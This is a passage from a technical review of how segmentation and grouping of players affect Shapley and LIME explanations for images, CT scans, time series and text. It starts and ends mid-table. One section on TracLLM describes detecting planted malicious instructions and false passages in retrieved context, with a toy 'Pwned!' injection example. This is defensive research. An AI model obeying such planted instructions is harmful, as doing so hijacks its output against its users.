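| 4×4 grid, ignoring the text | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.13 |
| Text boxes only | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| Text boxes and the rest as one region | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Text boxes and 4×4 grid | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Text boxes and 10×10 grid | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| Text boxes and 20×10 grid | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
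| Text boxes and 30×10 grid | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

Telnoff and colleagues attribute their regions' better results partly to a closer match with the structure of the page and partly to the smaller number of regions. For consistency, the number of regions seems to matter more. The most consistent segmentation was the 4×4 grid, which cuts through text and tables. The text boxes are the same in the last five rows, yet consistency falls steadily as the grid around them gets finer. They also plotted consistency against the number of regions for each page, and consistency declined as the number grew.

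Insertion fell from 0.76 to 0.18 when the paper around the text boxes became one extra region. One more region barely changes the sampling, so the number of regions cannot explain the fall, but the extra region changes what LIME can hide. With text boxes only, the paper between them belongs to no region. If that paper always stays visible, the insertion curve starts from black boxes on white paper with text boxes only and from an entirely black page with the extra region, so the areas under the two curves are not comparable. The extra region also gave the highest R² in the table, so a linear model that fits well can still rank the regions badly.

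### Why more regions make the scores noisier

A short calculation shows how the number of regions affects consistency. Suppose LIME makes N copies of an image with d regions and shows each region with probability 1/2. The calculation ignores the kernel that Telnoff and colleagues print, because it gives most copies similar weights. Let V be the variance of the model's output over the copies, and let R² be the share of V that the best linear model explains.

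A region that is visible half the time and has the coefficient β contributes β²/4 to the variance. The average squared coefficient is therefore 4R²V/d. The squared sampling error of each estimated coefficient is about 4(1−R²)V/(N−d). Dividing the average squared coefficient by this error gives the signal-to-noise ratio

$$q=\frac{R^2}{1-R^2}\cdot\frac{N-d}{d}$$

and the scores from two independent runs have an expected correlation of at most about q/(1+q). More regions hurt twice, because they make each coefficient smaller on average and leave fewer copies to estimate it. The table assumes R² = 0.3.

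| Regions | Highest expected correlation with 1,000 copies | Copies needed to reach 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.96 | 352 |
| 50 | 0.89 | 1,100 |
| 100 | 0.79 | 2,200 |
| 200 | 0.63 | 4,400 |
| 300 | 0.50 | 6,600 |

These correlations cover much the same range as the measured consistencies, although the calculation knows nothing about borders.

Using more regions also inflates R² if the explainer measures it on the same copies it used for the fit. A regression with d coefficients fitted to N copies reaches an R² of about d/N even when the outputs are pure noise, so 300 regions and 1,000 copies give about 0.3. This may be why R² rises from 0.24 to 0.29 between the 10×10 and the 30×10 grid while consistency falls. Quickshift's 0.39 could have the same cause.

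In *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations*, Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2024) describe a further problem, which is that the visible share of a random copy stays closer to one half as the number of regions grows. With 16 regions, about one copy in 26 shows at least three quarters of them. With 50 regions, about one in 6,500 does, and with 200, practically none do. If the model responds in much the same way to every half-hidden image, the linear model has almost nothing to fit. They tested LIME with 1,000 copies of a hyena photograph that a classifier labels correctly with a probability of 99.46%. With 50 regions, LIME's scores still identified the important ones, but as the number of regions rose to 200, the scores shrank and became nearly uniform. They propose drawing the number of visible regions evenly first, then picking the regions at random and correcting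 the weights for the change.

Shapley explanations share only some of these problems. Kernel SHAP's weights favour images that show very few or nearly all regions, and its usual implementation draws more of them, so the outputs vary more. But it still has to estimate one coefficient per player from a limited number of model calls. Explainers that average over random orders of entry face the same limit, because each order takes about one call per player. A budget of 2,000 calls allows 50 orders with 40 players but only 5 with 400.

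Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, tested a version of Kernel SHAP on photographs divided into 49 regions. They removed pixels once with the least important first and once with the most important first, and subtracted the average class probability of the second sequence from that of the first. The difference was 6.8 percentage points with 50 randomly masked copies, barely more than the number of coefficients. It rose to 22.3 with 400 copies, and to 24.0 with 4,000 or 8,000, depending on the network.

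Extra model calls reduce only the sampling noise, so an experimenter can isolate the effect of the segment borders by adding calls until each segmentation gives stable scores and then comparing the scores.

### Identification codes that SLIC missed

Many RVL-CDIP pages carry an identification code that reveals their category. Telnoff and colleagues cite Saifullah and co-authors, who found that classifiers rely on these codes in 25–50% of predictions and that ordinary LIME explanations fail to show this reliance. To test whether text boxes do better, Telnoff's team checked 60 pages by hand. On 15 of them, LIME with text boxes gave the code the highest score. With SLIC regions, the code was among the top five on only 5 of these 15 pages. On the other 10, its average rank was about 39 and its lowest rank was 71.

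For a user who wants to find shortcuts, this is the most valuable result in the study. The text boxes revealed the classifier's reliance on the codes, which would mislead anyone who trusted it on pages without them. However, the sample is small and includes only pages where the text boxes had already succeeded, so the comparison cannot show whether SLIC ever finds codes that text boxes miss. Telnoff and colleagues also did not report covering the code on those 15 pages to see whether the prediction changed. Other researchers they cite did cover the codes, and the accuracy of several models dropped substantially.

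Telnoff and colleagues attribute SLIC's failure to its coarse regions, which they say merge the small code with its surroundings and dilute its score. This explanation is probably incomplete, because a LIME score measures the effect of hiding an entire region, so a region that contains the code and some blank paper should score about as much as the code alone. SLIC may instead have cut the code into pieces, or its scores may have been too noisy. The ranks fit the noise explanation well, since a random order of 71 regions would give an average rank of 38.5 once the top five places are excluded. Many more copies would have moved the codes up the ranking if noise is the cause, but not if the borders cut through the codes.

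### Organs and cells in CT scans

Brioso, Sichili and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient KernelSHAP Explanations for Patch-based 3D Medical Image Segmentation*, explain a 3D nnU-Net whose output is itself a segmentation, marking the lymph nodes and spleen in whole-body CT scans for planning radiotherapy. They trained the network on 32 patients and explained its output on 8 others. For each scan, a user selects the part of the output to explain. The explainer then masks only the surrounding volume that can influence that part, replacing voxels (the pixels of a 3D scan) with air.

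The study compares three kinds of players. Whole organs are segmented by another network, TotalSegmentator. Regular cells are equal blocks on a three-dimensional lattice. Hybrid cells are the same blocks cut along the organ borders, with the background between organs removed.

Kernel SHAP needs a single number for each masked scan, so Brioso and colleagues tried four value functions. The Dice score measures the overlap between the network's segmentations of the masked and intact scans. A true-positive score adds up the network's raw outputs where the two segmentations overlap, and a false-positive score penalises voxels marked only on the masked scan. A soft Dice score both rewards overlap and penalises the newly marked voxels.

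They then removed players from highest to lowest score and recorded the average drop in the value function. The normalised version divides this drop by the drop after removing every player. The table shows averages over the 8 scans.

| | Whole organs | Regular cells | Hybrid cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players | about 9 | several hundred | several hundred |
| Coalitions sampled | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
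| Running time | 1 h 2 min | 2 h 32 min | 2 h 3 min |
| Average drop, Dice | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.26 |
| Normalised drop, Dice | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Normalised drop, true positives | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Normalised drop, false positives | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.82 |

Nine organs have only 512 coalitions, so an exact calculation would have taken about half as many model calls as the sample of 1,000.

Regular cells have by far the largest drop in Dice, but this is little evidence of a good explanation. Brioso and colleagues point out that some cells contain the lymph nodes or spleen themselves, and the air that replaces a removed cell has no lymph nodes to mark. An average drop of 0.99 means that almost none of the marking was left after about the first 1% of removals, perhaps three or four cells out of 300. The map therefore mostly shows that the network must see the target to mark it. Brioso and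 colleagues call comparisons between the three kinds of players "not entirely fair" for this reason.

Removing every organ, by contrast, seems to lower the Dice score by only about 0.26, an estimate obtained by dividing the average drop by the normalised drop. The network still marks most of the same voxels, presumably because lymph nodes belong to no organ in the list and stay visible in every coalition. The organ scores therefore add up to roughly a quarter of the Dice score, and the baseline accounts for the rest. A reader who sees a bright organ on the map could easily overestimate how much the network depends on it.

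The ranking changes with the false-positive score, on which hybrid cells do best after normalisation. The paper uses "false positive" in an unusual sense, for a voxel that the network marks on the masked scan but not on the intact one. The score is therefore always 0 on the intact scan, even if the network's original marking is wrong, and it measures how the network reacts when organs are cut out and replaced with air. This definition conflicts with the paper's definition of the region of interest as part of the network's original marking, which cannot contain such voxels, so the experiments must have used a larger region.

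The example maps all come from one scan. With whole organs as players, the maps highlight the structures near the target. With hybrid cells, they show that parts of one organ can have opposite effects on the false-positive score, which are added together when the organ gets a single score. Some of this detail may be noise, since 2,000 coalitions leave only a handful for each of several hundred players. Brioso and colleagues checked that the scores were stable but published no figures from the check. They call the results preliminary because they studied only eight scans, and no clinician assessed the maps.

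None of the comparisons in this study isolates the effect of borders. Whole organs and hybrid cells differ greatly in number, and hybrid cells differ from regular cells in how much of the scan they cover as well as in their borders.

### Equal numbers of regions

Pihlgren and Främling came closest to testing borders alone. They compared a 7×7 grid with SLIC started from 49 centres, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks (AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50). Both used masks that faded smoothly at the borders. With one score per region, replacing the grid with SLIC raised their measure from 14.6 to 17.5 for SHAP and from 15.0 to 17.4 for LIME. For a given segmentation, SHAP and LIME differed by at most 0.4. The gain from better borders is small compared with the 15.5 points that SHAP gained between 50 and 400 random copies.

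Their SHAP scores are not exact Shapley values. According to the article's formula, they multiply both sides of the regression by the kernel, which squares Kernel SHAP's weights. SLIC's advantage appeared with all five ways of calculating scores that they tried, so it probably doesn't depend on this detail.

The advantage of better borders is less clear with partition trees. In *MorphoSHAP*, Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi (2026) ran ShapBPT's program with its colour-based tree and with the axis-aligned tree, on five datasets and three networks. The axis-aligned tree had the better insertion score on four datasets, and the colour-based tree had the better deletion score on four. On ImageNet, the axis-aligned tree scored 0.85 on insertion and 0.28 on deletion, and the colour-based tree scored 0.79 and 0.18. ShapBPT's own benchmark showed the same split for ResNet-50. For a vision transformer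 on ImageNet, the colour-based tree scored better on both measures, as in ShapBPT's results.

MorphoSHAP uses connected bright or dark shapes as players in Kernel SHAP, and reports an insertion score of 0.88 on ImageNet, against 0.74 for SLIC regions. This comparison does not isolate the effect of borders either. With the same budget of 1,024 coalitions, MorphoSHAP took 0.13 seconds per image and the SLIC version took 0.82, most likely because most images had only a few shapes. Seven players, for example, have only 128 possible coalitions. The pixels outside all shapes also stay visible, so MorphoSHAP's insertion curve starts from a partly visible photograph.

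Segmentations are simpler to compare in time series, where a segment has only a beginning and an end. Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification*, estimated Shapley values over segments from eight algorithms, using five datasets and four classifiers. The number of segments affected explanation quality more than the algorithm did, and equal-length segments usually matched or beat those from more elaborate methods. There were exceptions, such as a ResNet classifying the brightness curves of stars. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) also found its results fairly insensitive to the minimum segment length, though it varied that length on only one dataset.

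Papadeas and colleagues also found that dividing each segment's score by its length improved results in the vast majority of cases. Without the division, every point in a long segment gets the segment's full score, so a deletion test removes long segments too early. The same can happen with superpixels of very different sizes. A sky that covers half of a photograph and scores 0.2 would rank above a small face that scores 0.15, although the face contributes far more per pixel.

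## Text grouped into words, phrases and sentences

Text comes already divided into words and sentences, whereas an image explainer has to find its regions. A text explainer still has to choose a level of grouping, because a language model processes tokens and readers think in larger units. This choice changes both the number of players and their scores.

A classifier might score the review "The film was not very watchable" as the probability that it is positive minus the probability that it is negative. Suppose its tokenizer splits "watchable" into "watch" and "able", neither token affects the score without the other, and the words "the film was" never affect it.

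| Visible words | Output |
|---|---|
| "not", "very", both or neither | 0 |
| "watchable" | 0.6 |
| "very watchable" | 0.9 |
| "not watchable" | −0.9 |
| "not very watchable" | −0.3 |

The Shapley values at three levels are as follows.

| Players | "not" | "very" | "watchable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | −0.425 | 0.175 | −0.025 for each piece |
| Words | −0.65 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| The whole phrase | −0.3 for all three words | | |

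With tokens as players, the Shapley values of the two pieces of "watchable" add up to −0.05, so the word seems to make the review more negative. With words as players, its value is 0.1. The difference comes mainly from an interaction of −1.5 between "not" and "watchable", which is split equally among the players involved. "Watchable" gets half of it as one player and two thirds as two.

The word scores are easier to read, but they don't show how much each word's contribution depends on context. The 0.1 for "watchable" averages contributions that range from −0.9, when only "not" is already present, to 0.9, when only "very" is. A single score for the phrase has the right sign and size, but it doesn't show that "watchable" would make the review positive without "not".

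### The SHAP library's token tree

The SHAP library's partition explainer needs a tree of tokens to explain text. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, found no paper that describes using the explainer on text.

The library builds the tree by starting with single tokens and repeatedly joining two neighbouring groups. It chooses each pair by a short list of hand-written rules, without using the classifier. It joins the pieces of a word first, favouring small groups over large ones and delaying joins across a comma or the end of a sentence. The explainer then works down the tree with the same recursion and limited budget as for images.

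Joining word pieces first removes the problem with "watchable", because its two pieces always split the score of the whole word. Rules based on length and punctuation can still separate words that belong together in meaning. If they join equally short neighbours from the left, the example becomes "the film", "was not" and "very watchable", which separates "not" from the words it negates. The table shows how the word scores depend on the first cut through the phrase.

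| First cut | "not" | "very" | "watchable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not" / "very watchable" | −0.6 | 0.225 | 0.075 |
| "not very" / "watchable" | −0.675 | 0.225 | 0.15 |

The score of "watchable" doubles from one tree to the other. The difference comes from the interaction among all three words, since "very" softens the negation.

Long texts are rarely split all the way into single words. Fully expanding a balanced tree over a 256-token paragraph takes 43,692 model calls, so with a few hundred calls most sentences remain in blocks. For a model that generates text, the library also gives each input block a separate score for each output token. Monteiro Paes and colleagues added these scores to get one score per block for the complete output, which is valid because the scores are linear.

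### L-Shapley and C-Shapley

Before language models could write long answers, explainers for text mostly dealt with classifiers of reviews and news. Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *L-Shapley and C-Shapley*, kept single words as players and reduced the number of coalitions. They assumed that words interact mainly with their neighbours. L-Shapley computes an ordinary Shapley value in a small game that consists of word i and the k words on either side. With N_k(i) for this neighbourhood, the score is

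$$\hat\varphi_i^{\,k}=\frac{1}{|N_k(i)|}\sum_{\substack{T\subseteq N_k(i)\\ i\in T}}\frac{1}{\binom{|N_k(i)|-1}{|T|-1}}\,\bigl[v(T)-v(T\setminus\{i\})\bigr]$$

where v(T) is the log probability of the predicted class with every word outside T replaced by padding, a filler token without meaning. Scoring all d words of a text takes 4^k·d model calls, so the number grows in proportion to the length of the text.

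The formula hides everything outside the neighbourhood, which can greatly change the result. In the example, the neighbourhood of "not" for k = 1 is "was not very". The classifier outputs 0 for every part of it, so "not" scores 0. The neighbourhood of "watchable" contains "very" but leaves out "not", and "watchable" scores 0.75. Together with the 0.25 for "very", the scores add up to 1, although the classifier's output is −0.3. With k = 2, the neighbourhood of "not" includes "watchable", and "not" gets its full score of −0.65.

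C-Shapley also drops coalitions with gaps. For the review sentence "It is not heartwarming or entertaining", an ordinary Shapley calculation evaluates inputs such as "It not heartwarming", which hardly ever occur in real text. C-Shapley considers only unbroken runs of words U that contain word i:

$$\tilde\varphi_i^{\,k}=\sum_{U}\frac{2}{(|U|+2)(|U|+1)|U|}\,\bigl[v(U)-v(U\setminus\{i\})\bigr]$$

The fraction is the probability that, when words enter in random order, the unbroken run around word i consists of exactly the words of U just after i enters. It is correct only when there is a hidden word on each side of the run, so runs that touch the beginning or end of the text need a larger weight. With unlimited run length, C-Shapley equals the Myerson value, a rule from game theory for players who can cooperate only through links, if separate runs affect the output additively. That condition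 fails in the example. Every run that contains "not" and "watchable" also contains "very", so C-Shapley leaves out the combination "not watchable". Even with the correct weights at the end of the sentence, it gives "not" a score of −0.4 instead of −0.65.

If a word is almost independent of the distant words once the nearby ones are known, whether or not the label is also known, L-Shapley's expected error is at most 4ε, where ε measures the remaining dependence. C-Shapley's expected error is at most 6ε under a similar condition for every run of consecutive words. These conditions are hard to check for a particular model and text.

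Chen and his co-authors compared L-Shapley and C-Shapley with LIME, Kernel SHAP and Shapley values estimated from random orders. Each method was limited to four model calls per word. This was enough for L-Shapley to use one neighbour on each side of a word, and for a regression-based version of C-Shapley to use all runs of up to four words. The researchers masked the highest-scoring words in 1,000 test texts and measured how far the model's log-odds fell.

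| Texts | Classifier and accuracy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | word-based convolutional network, 90.1% | L-Shapley best, LIME, Kernel SHAP and C-Shapley slightly behind |
| AG's News | character-based convolutional network, 90.09% | L-Shapley and C-Shapley ahead of the others |
| Yahoo! Answers | LSTM, a recurrent network, 70.84% | C-Shapley ahead by a large margin, L-Shapley poor |

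They suggest that the LSTM picks up longer phrases, which L-Shapley with one neighbour cannot capture. This fits the example with "not", where the score also depended on whether the neighbourhood included the word that "not" negates.

### HEDGE

HEDGE, by Chen, Zheng and Ji (2020), in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection*, lets the classifier determine the tree. It starts with the whole text as one span. At each step it considers every possible cut of every span, measures how strongly the two resulting pieces j₁ and j₂ interact, and makes the cut with the lowest interaction score. After n − 1 steps, a text of n words has become single words. The interaction score is

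$$\phi(j_1,j_2)=\sum_{S}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-2)!}{(M-1)!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{j_1,j_2\})-v(S\cup\{j_1\})-v(S\cup\{j_2\})+v(S)\bigr]$$

where v is the probability of the predicted class, S runs over sets of spans next to j₁ and j₂, and M is the number of spans considered, including j₁ and j₂. HEDGE looks at only two neighbouring spans, which keeps the number of model calls manageable.

HEDGE cuts first where the signed interaction is lowest. In the example, cuts among "the film was" have an interaction of 0, so they come early. Inside "not very watchable", a cut after "not" has an interaction of 0.6 and a cut after "very" has 0.45, so HEDGE separates "watchable" from "not very". It also cuts early between two spans that duplicate each other, because their interaction is negative.

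HEDGE scores a span as the probability of the predicted class when only that span is visible, minus the highest probability of any other class. It doesn't use Shapley values for these scores. For the prediction "negative", the phrase "not very watchable" scores 0.3, "watchable" scores −0.6 and "not very" scores 0. These scores show that the phrase is negative even though it contains the positive word "watchable". None of the three levels of Shapley values shows this. However, the scores of the parts don't add up to the score of the whole.

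Chen, Zheng and Ji give similar examples from real classifiers. BERT, a transformer, correctly classified a review that contained "not a bad", and HEDGE kept the phrase together in its first cuts. An LSTM got the same review wrong, and HEDGE showed no interaction between "not" and "bad" in that model. They also tried building the tree from the bottom up. For "a waste of good performance", that version joined "waste" and "good" only at the very top, while cutting from the top down kept "waste of good" together.

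The scores were tested by removing the highest-scoring 20% of words and measuring the average fall in the predicted class's probability. On short film reviews classified by BERT, the fall was 0.479 for HEDGE, 0.464 for leaving out one word at a time, and 0.462 for Shapley values estimated from random orders. On longer IMDB reviews, the falls were 0.411, 0.335 and 0.355 respectively. The random-order estimate needed about 200 times as much computation as HEDGE. This test uses only the scores of single words at the bottom of the tree, so it does not evaluate the phrases.

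A second test, which does concern phrases, scatters the words of the highest-scoring span at random through the rest of the text. On the short reviews, the probability fell by 0.124 with BERT and by 0.020 with the LSTM, so BERT seems to depend more on word order within these spans. The fall also depends on the span's length, since scattering a span that covers most of the review scrambles the review. HEDGE's best spans can be very long, and its developers capped them at five words for a study with people. In that study, nine crowd workers guessed the LSTM's predictions on 100 reviews from the explanations, and were right for 89% with HEDGE, 85% with LIME and 56% with Kernel SHAP.

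### Sentences first, then words

HEDGE needs a classifier, because its scores compare the predicted class with the others. MExGen, the framework of Monteiro Paes and colleagues, applies to models that generate summaries and answers. It first turns the output into a number. If the model's probabilities are available, the number is the average log probability of the original output's tokens. Otherwise, it measures how similar the output for an altered input is to the original output.

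MExGen divides the input by grammar. A parser finds the sentences and words, then each sentence is cut into phrases up to a maximum length and some short phrases are rejoined. The explainer scores the sentences first, picks a few, automatically or at the user's request, and replaces only those with their phrases or words. The next round therefore has players of different sizes, with most of the text still in whole sentences. A user can also exclude parts that need no score, such as the word "Context:" in a prompt template.

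One of MExGen's scoring methods is based on L-Shapley. It hides a few units near the one it is scoring and leaves the rest of the text visible, whereas the 2018 version hides everything outside the neighbourhood. With one neighbour on each side in the example, "watchable" stays visible, and adding "not" lowers the output by 1.2 or 1.5, depending on whether "very" is hidden. MExGen therefore detects the negation that L-Shapley misses with the same neighbourhood. Its scores describe the effects of small changes to the original text and do not estimate the full Shapley values, which depend largely on heavily masked inputs.

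Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested MExGen on two sets of news articles for summarisation and one set of questions about short passages, using models of 306 million to 20 billion parameters. They gave the SHAP partition explainer and a LIME implementation at least as many model calls as MExGen, and report that MExGen's explanations were more faithful to the models near the original input. LIME scored the same sentences and phrases as MExGen, so that comparison tests the scoring method. The partition explainer used its own token tree, so a difference from MExGen can come from the units, the scoring or both.

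### Sentence scores from tokens

MExGen treats a sentence as a player instead of scoring every token and adding up the scores in each sentence. As the game with the dog's head showed, the two methods can give a sentence different scores when at least three players interact, and a sentence easily contains dozens of interacting tokens.

*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) adds up token scores, but it also replaces the game. It aims to find which part of a supplied text supports a particular word in a model's answer, such as a year. For every token in the text, the method stores an embedding (a list of numbers that represents meaning) of the words before it in its sentence. To explain an answer token, it embeds the question and the answer up to that point and looks for the most similar stored entries. A coalition of context tokens is worth 1 if its nearest entries, weighted by similarity,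 mostly predict the answer token, and 0 otherwise. The method never runs the language model on masked text, and a known algorithm computes exact Shapley values for this game in time that grows with the square of the number of tokens.

Adding up token values can give a different result from treating sentences as players. Suppose only the nearest entry counts, as in the experiments of Xiao and colleagues, and the three nearest tokens are, in order, correct, wrong and correct. Their Shapley values are 5/6, −1/6 and 1/3. If the first two are in sentence A and the third is in sentence B, the sums are 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B. With the sentences as players, either one alone gives a value of 1, so each scores 1/2. A has the higher sum because it contains the nearest match, which matters if the question is which sentence most resembles the answer. But the sums don't show that B alone would have done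 as well.

Xiao and colleagues report results for Llama-3-8B in which ContextCite, a version of LIME whose units are sentences, used 64 random subsets of the text.

| Test | TokenShapley | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Right passage for marked words, QuoteSum (1,319 examples) | 92.5% | 83.9% for similarity of hidden states |
| Right passage for marked words, Verifiability-Granular (197 examples) | 82.2% | 70.8% for similarity of hidden states |
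| Right sentences, Natural Questions, F1 for the top five | 0.417 | 0.405 for ContextCite |
| Fall in the log probability of a news summary after removing the chosen sentences | 1.01 | 1.38 for ContextCite |

The first three tests compare the scores with human labels, and only the last measures what the language model does. ContextCite did better on the last test, and Xiao and colleagues point out that it optimises this measure directly. The evidence favours the token game for locating a source and the sentence units for predicting the model's behaviour, though the two methods differ in too many other ways to attribute these results to the units alone.

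Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested both methods and two others on questions that the model answers more accurately with the supplied text. With Llama 3 8B, removing the passage that TokenShapley ranked first eliminated only 6% of that gain in accuracy, compared with 38% for ContextCite's top passage. Most of the shares of the gain lost with the other methods are multiples of one eighth, so they may be based on few questions.

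Trinh and colleagues also found that all four methods rank passages differently after the model has learned the text's contents in training. They regard this as unfaithful, because the passage still supports the answer. However, an explainer that removes passages measures how much the model needs each passage, not how well the passage supports the answer, so a low score is correct when the model no longer needs it.

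### Searching a long context

When a model answers from 200 retrieved passages, there are too many of them to compute exact Shapley values, and most are usually irrelevant. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) searches these passages much as h-Shap searches an image. It halves the text repeatedly until there are more than K groups, scores the groups and keeps the K best. It then halves those and scores again, until each remaining group is a single passage.

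With 200 passages, K = 5 and Shapley estimates from five random orders, this takes six rounds and about 290 model calls. Scoring the passages directly with five orders takes 1,000 calls. The later rounds also use shorter inputs because they leave out the discarded passages.

Unlike h-Shap, TracLLM treats all the surviving groups as players in the same game. Suppose one passage gives Bob's favourite phrase as "Pwned!" and another, far away, instructs the model to output Bob's favourite phrase. Neither passage alone makes the model output "Pwned!". h-Shap would miss both, as it does with two distant regions of an image. TracLLM keeps both groups in every round and gives each a score of 1/2.

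Wang and colleagues prove that the search finds every responsible passage under three conditions. A coalition must be worth 1 if the model produces exactly the original output and 0 otherwise. K must be at least the number of responsible passages. The output must appear either only when all responsible passages are present, or whenever at least one of them is. These two cases match the earlier strict and lenient dog classifiers, so if the responsible passages are spread over m groups, each of those groups scores 1/m and all others score 0. There are at most K such groups, so the search never discards one.

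The guarantee requires exact Shapley values. With K = 5, a round has at most ten groups, so computing them exactly would take at most 1,024 calls. Five random orders give only estimates. If an answer needs five passages in five different groups, each order credits only the last of those groups to be added. Each needed group therefore has a (4/5)⁵, or 33%, chance of never being credited, in which case its estimated score is 0, the same as that of an irrelevant group.

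The condition on K matters in the strict case. If an answer needs six passages and K is 5, the search may discard one of them. The model then cannot produce the answer from the remaining passages, so every remaining group scores 0 and the rest of the search is arbitrary. In a similar situation h-Shap returns an empty map, so the user can see there is a problem, but TracLLM always returns K passages.

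In practice, Wang and colleagues average only the largest marginal contributions, for example the top 20%, because a passage that completes a chain of reasoning contributes nothing when it is added before the others. With five orders, the top 20% is just the largest contribution. They also run the search with several scoring methods and keep each passage's highest score. Both steps help keep necessary passages in the search, but neither preserves the Shapley value's property that scores add up to the output.

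The main experiments tested whether the methods could find planted malicious text. In the first, a false instruction appeared at five random places in a long document, and the units were 100-word passages. In the second, five of the retrieved passages were false. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on one dataset of each kind.

| Method | Planted instructions (MuSiQue), precision and recall | Seconds | False passages (NQ), precision and recall | Seconds |
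|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracLLM | 0.94 and 0.77 | 404 | 0.89 and 0.89 | 144 |
| Shapley values for single passages | 0.68 and 0.55 | 456 | 0.82 and 0.82 | 152 |
| Each passage tested alone | 0.94 and 0.77 | 4 | 0.87 and 0.87 | 2 |

TracLLM clearly beats sampled Shapley values for single passages at a similar running time, though part of its lead may come from the changed scores rather than the grouping. The simplest method, which gives the model one passage at a time, is about a hundred times faster and does as well as TracLLM on planted instructions and almost as well on false passages. This is expected when any one of the planted texts can produce the false answer. These two tests therefore provide little evidence about passages that affect the answer only in combination, where a search that considers all surviving groups together should help most.

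### Rewards for spans of text

Shapley values over text can also guide training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model scores a complete response, and the language model has to learn from that one number which tokens were good. *SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides the reward among parts of the response. The players are tokens in very short responses, phrases and clauses from a grammatical parser in medium ones, and sentences in long ones. The language model receives each part's score as a reward when it finishes writing that part. *SCAR* arranges the parts in nested groups and computes Owen values, as the SHAP library's partition explainer does.

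Cao and colleagues prove that dividing the reward leaves the best possible language model unchanged, because the scores always add up to the original reward. This holds for any division with the same total, including equal shares, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer Shapley values or a particular choice of players. The grouping can affect only how quickly and steadily the model learns. In three tasks (controlling sentiment, summarising and following instructions), training with SCAR converged faster and reached higher rewards than training with the single reward or with a division based on the reward model's attention weights. The choice of players depends on response length, which differs between the tasks, so these results don't show which level is best.

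SCAR sets the value of an empty response to 0, but the reward model may give blank text a different score. If that score is −2 and the response has four sentences, the Shapley formula adds −0.5 to each sentence's value, whatever its content. Nested Owen values divide the −2 unevenly, giving half of it to a sentence that the first cut separates from the other three.

Zhang (2025), in *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications*, presents SCAR as a remedy for methods that score unfinished responses, which are absent from the reward model's training data. SCAR starts from the complete text but then blanks out parts of it and scores what remains, so the reward model still receives inputs unlike those it was trained on.

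### Masking words and masking sentences

Most coalitions of words are not readable text. A ten-word sentence has 1,024 coalitions, and only 56 have no gap between the visible words. If its words are grouped into three phrases, seven of the eight coalitions have no gap. Larger players, such as whole sentences, also make the remaining gaps less harmful, because removing a sentence leaves its neighbours grammatical. Those neighbours can still lose their meaning, for instance when "It just sucks" remains and the sentence that named the film is gone.

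The explainers in this section replace removed text in different ways. HEDGE, L-Shapley and C-Shapley use padding, SCAR uses blanks, and MExGen uses a mask token or replacements suggested by a language model. The choice of replacement can change the scores for the same model and text, as the choice between grey and blurred baselines does for images.

Chen and Guo (2026), in *Shapley in Context*, write a neutral sentence by hand as the baseline. In their example, the financial language model FinBERT gives a sentiment of 0.94 to a report of strong earnings for the quarter. The baseline says that the company reported a financial statement for the year, and its sentiment is −0.04. Each player is a word or phrase that switches between its original and neutral wording, so every coalition is close to normal English. "Strong" scores 0.95, "earnings" scores 0.05 and "for this quarter" scores −0.02,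 which add up to the 0.98 difference between the two sentiments.

This works well for a short sentence with an obvious neutral version. Someone has to write that version for each text, and every score is relative to it, so the 0.05 for "earnings" measures the effect of using "earnings" instead of "financial statement". Negations are harder because the natural baseline for "not" is to leave it out, which gives the readable but strongly positive "The film was very watchable". Replacing "watchable" with a neutral word such as "long" while keeping "not" makes a new statement about the film.

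Leaving out large units is sometimes a realistic change, as when a retrieval system returns fewer passages. *SkillShapley* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with the written instructions that tell an AI agent how to carry out a task. Its players are whole blocks of instructions, such as a decision rule or an example, and it doesn't split a block if a part would be incomplete on its own. The blocks in a coalition stay in their original order, and the coalition's worth is the agent's success rate on a set of test tasks.

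Every coalition is then a shorter set of instructions that a person could have written, but evaluating it requires running the agent several times. Liu and colleagues also found that the blocks mostly contribute additively. If that holds for other instructions, merging two blocks would barely change the other blocks' scores. In "not very watchable", by contrast, even the choice between tokens and words determines whether "watchable" looks positive or negative.

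## Tests of whether a grouped explanation follows the model

Tests of grouped explanations often mix up three problems. The scores may be wrong for the groups the user chose because the explainer sampled too few coalitions or stopped early. They may be right for those groups but change a lot under another reasonable grouping, as the score of "watchable" did. A map may also give single pixels or tokens a share of their group's score that has little to do with their own effect.

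Only the first problem has a definite answer, because the model, the baseline and the groups together determine the exact scores. With twelve groups, a researcher can compute these scores in 4,096 model calls and compare any explainer's output with them. With more groups, repeating the estimate with new random coalitions gives a rough estimate of the sampling error, but not of the error from stopping a partition tree early. The usual tests in the literature don't measure these errors.

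### Deletion and insertion curves

Deletion and insertion curves use only the order of the scores, and exact Shapley values do not always produce the best order. Suppose a photograph shows two dogs and a lead, each covering a third of the image. Either dog alone raises the output for "dog" to 0.6, the second dog adds nothing, and the lead always adds 0.2. The exact Shapley values are 0.3 for each dog and 0.2 for the lead. The table gives the areas under the curves when both tests use the explainer's own baseline.

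| Order of importance | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| dog, dog, lead (Shapley values) | 0.53 | 0.47 |
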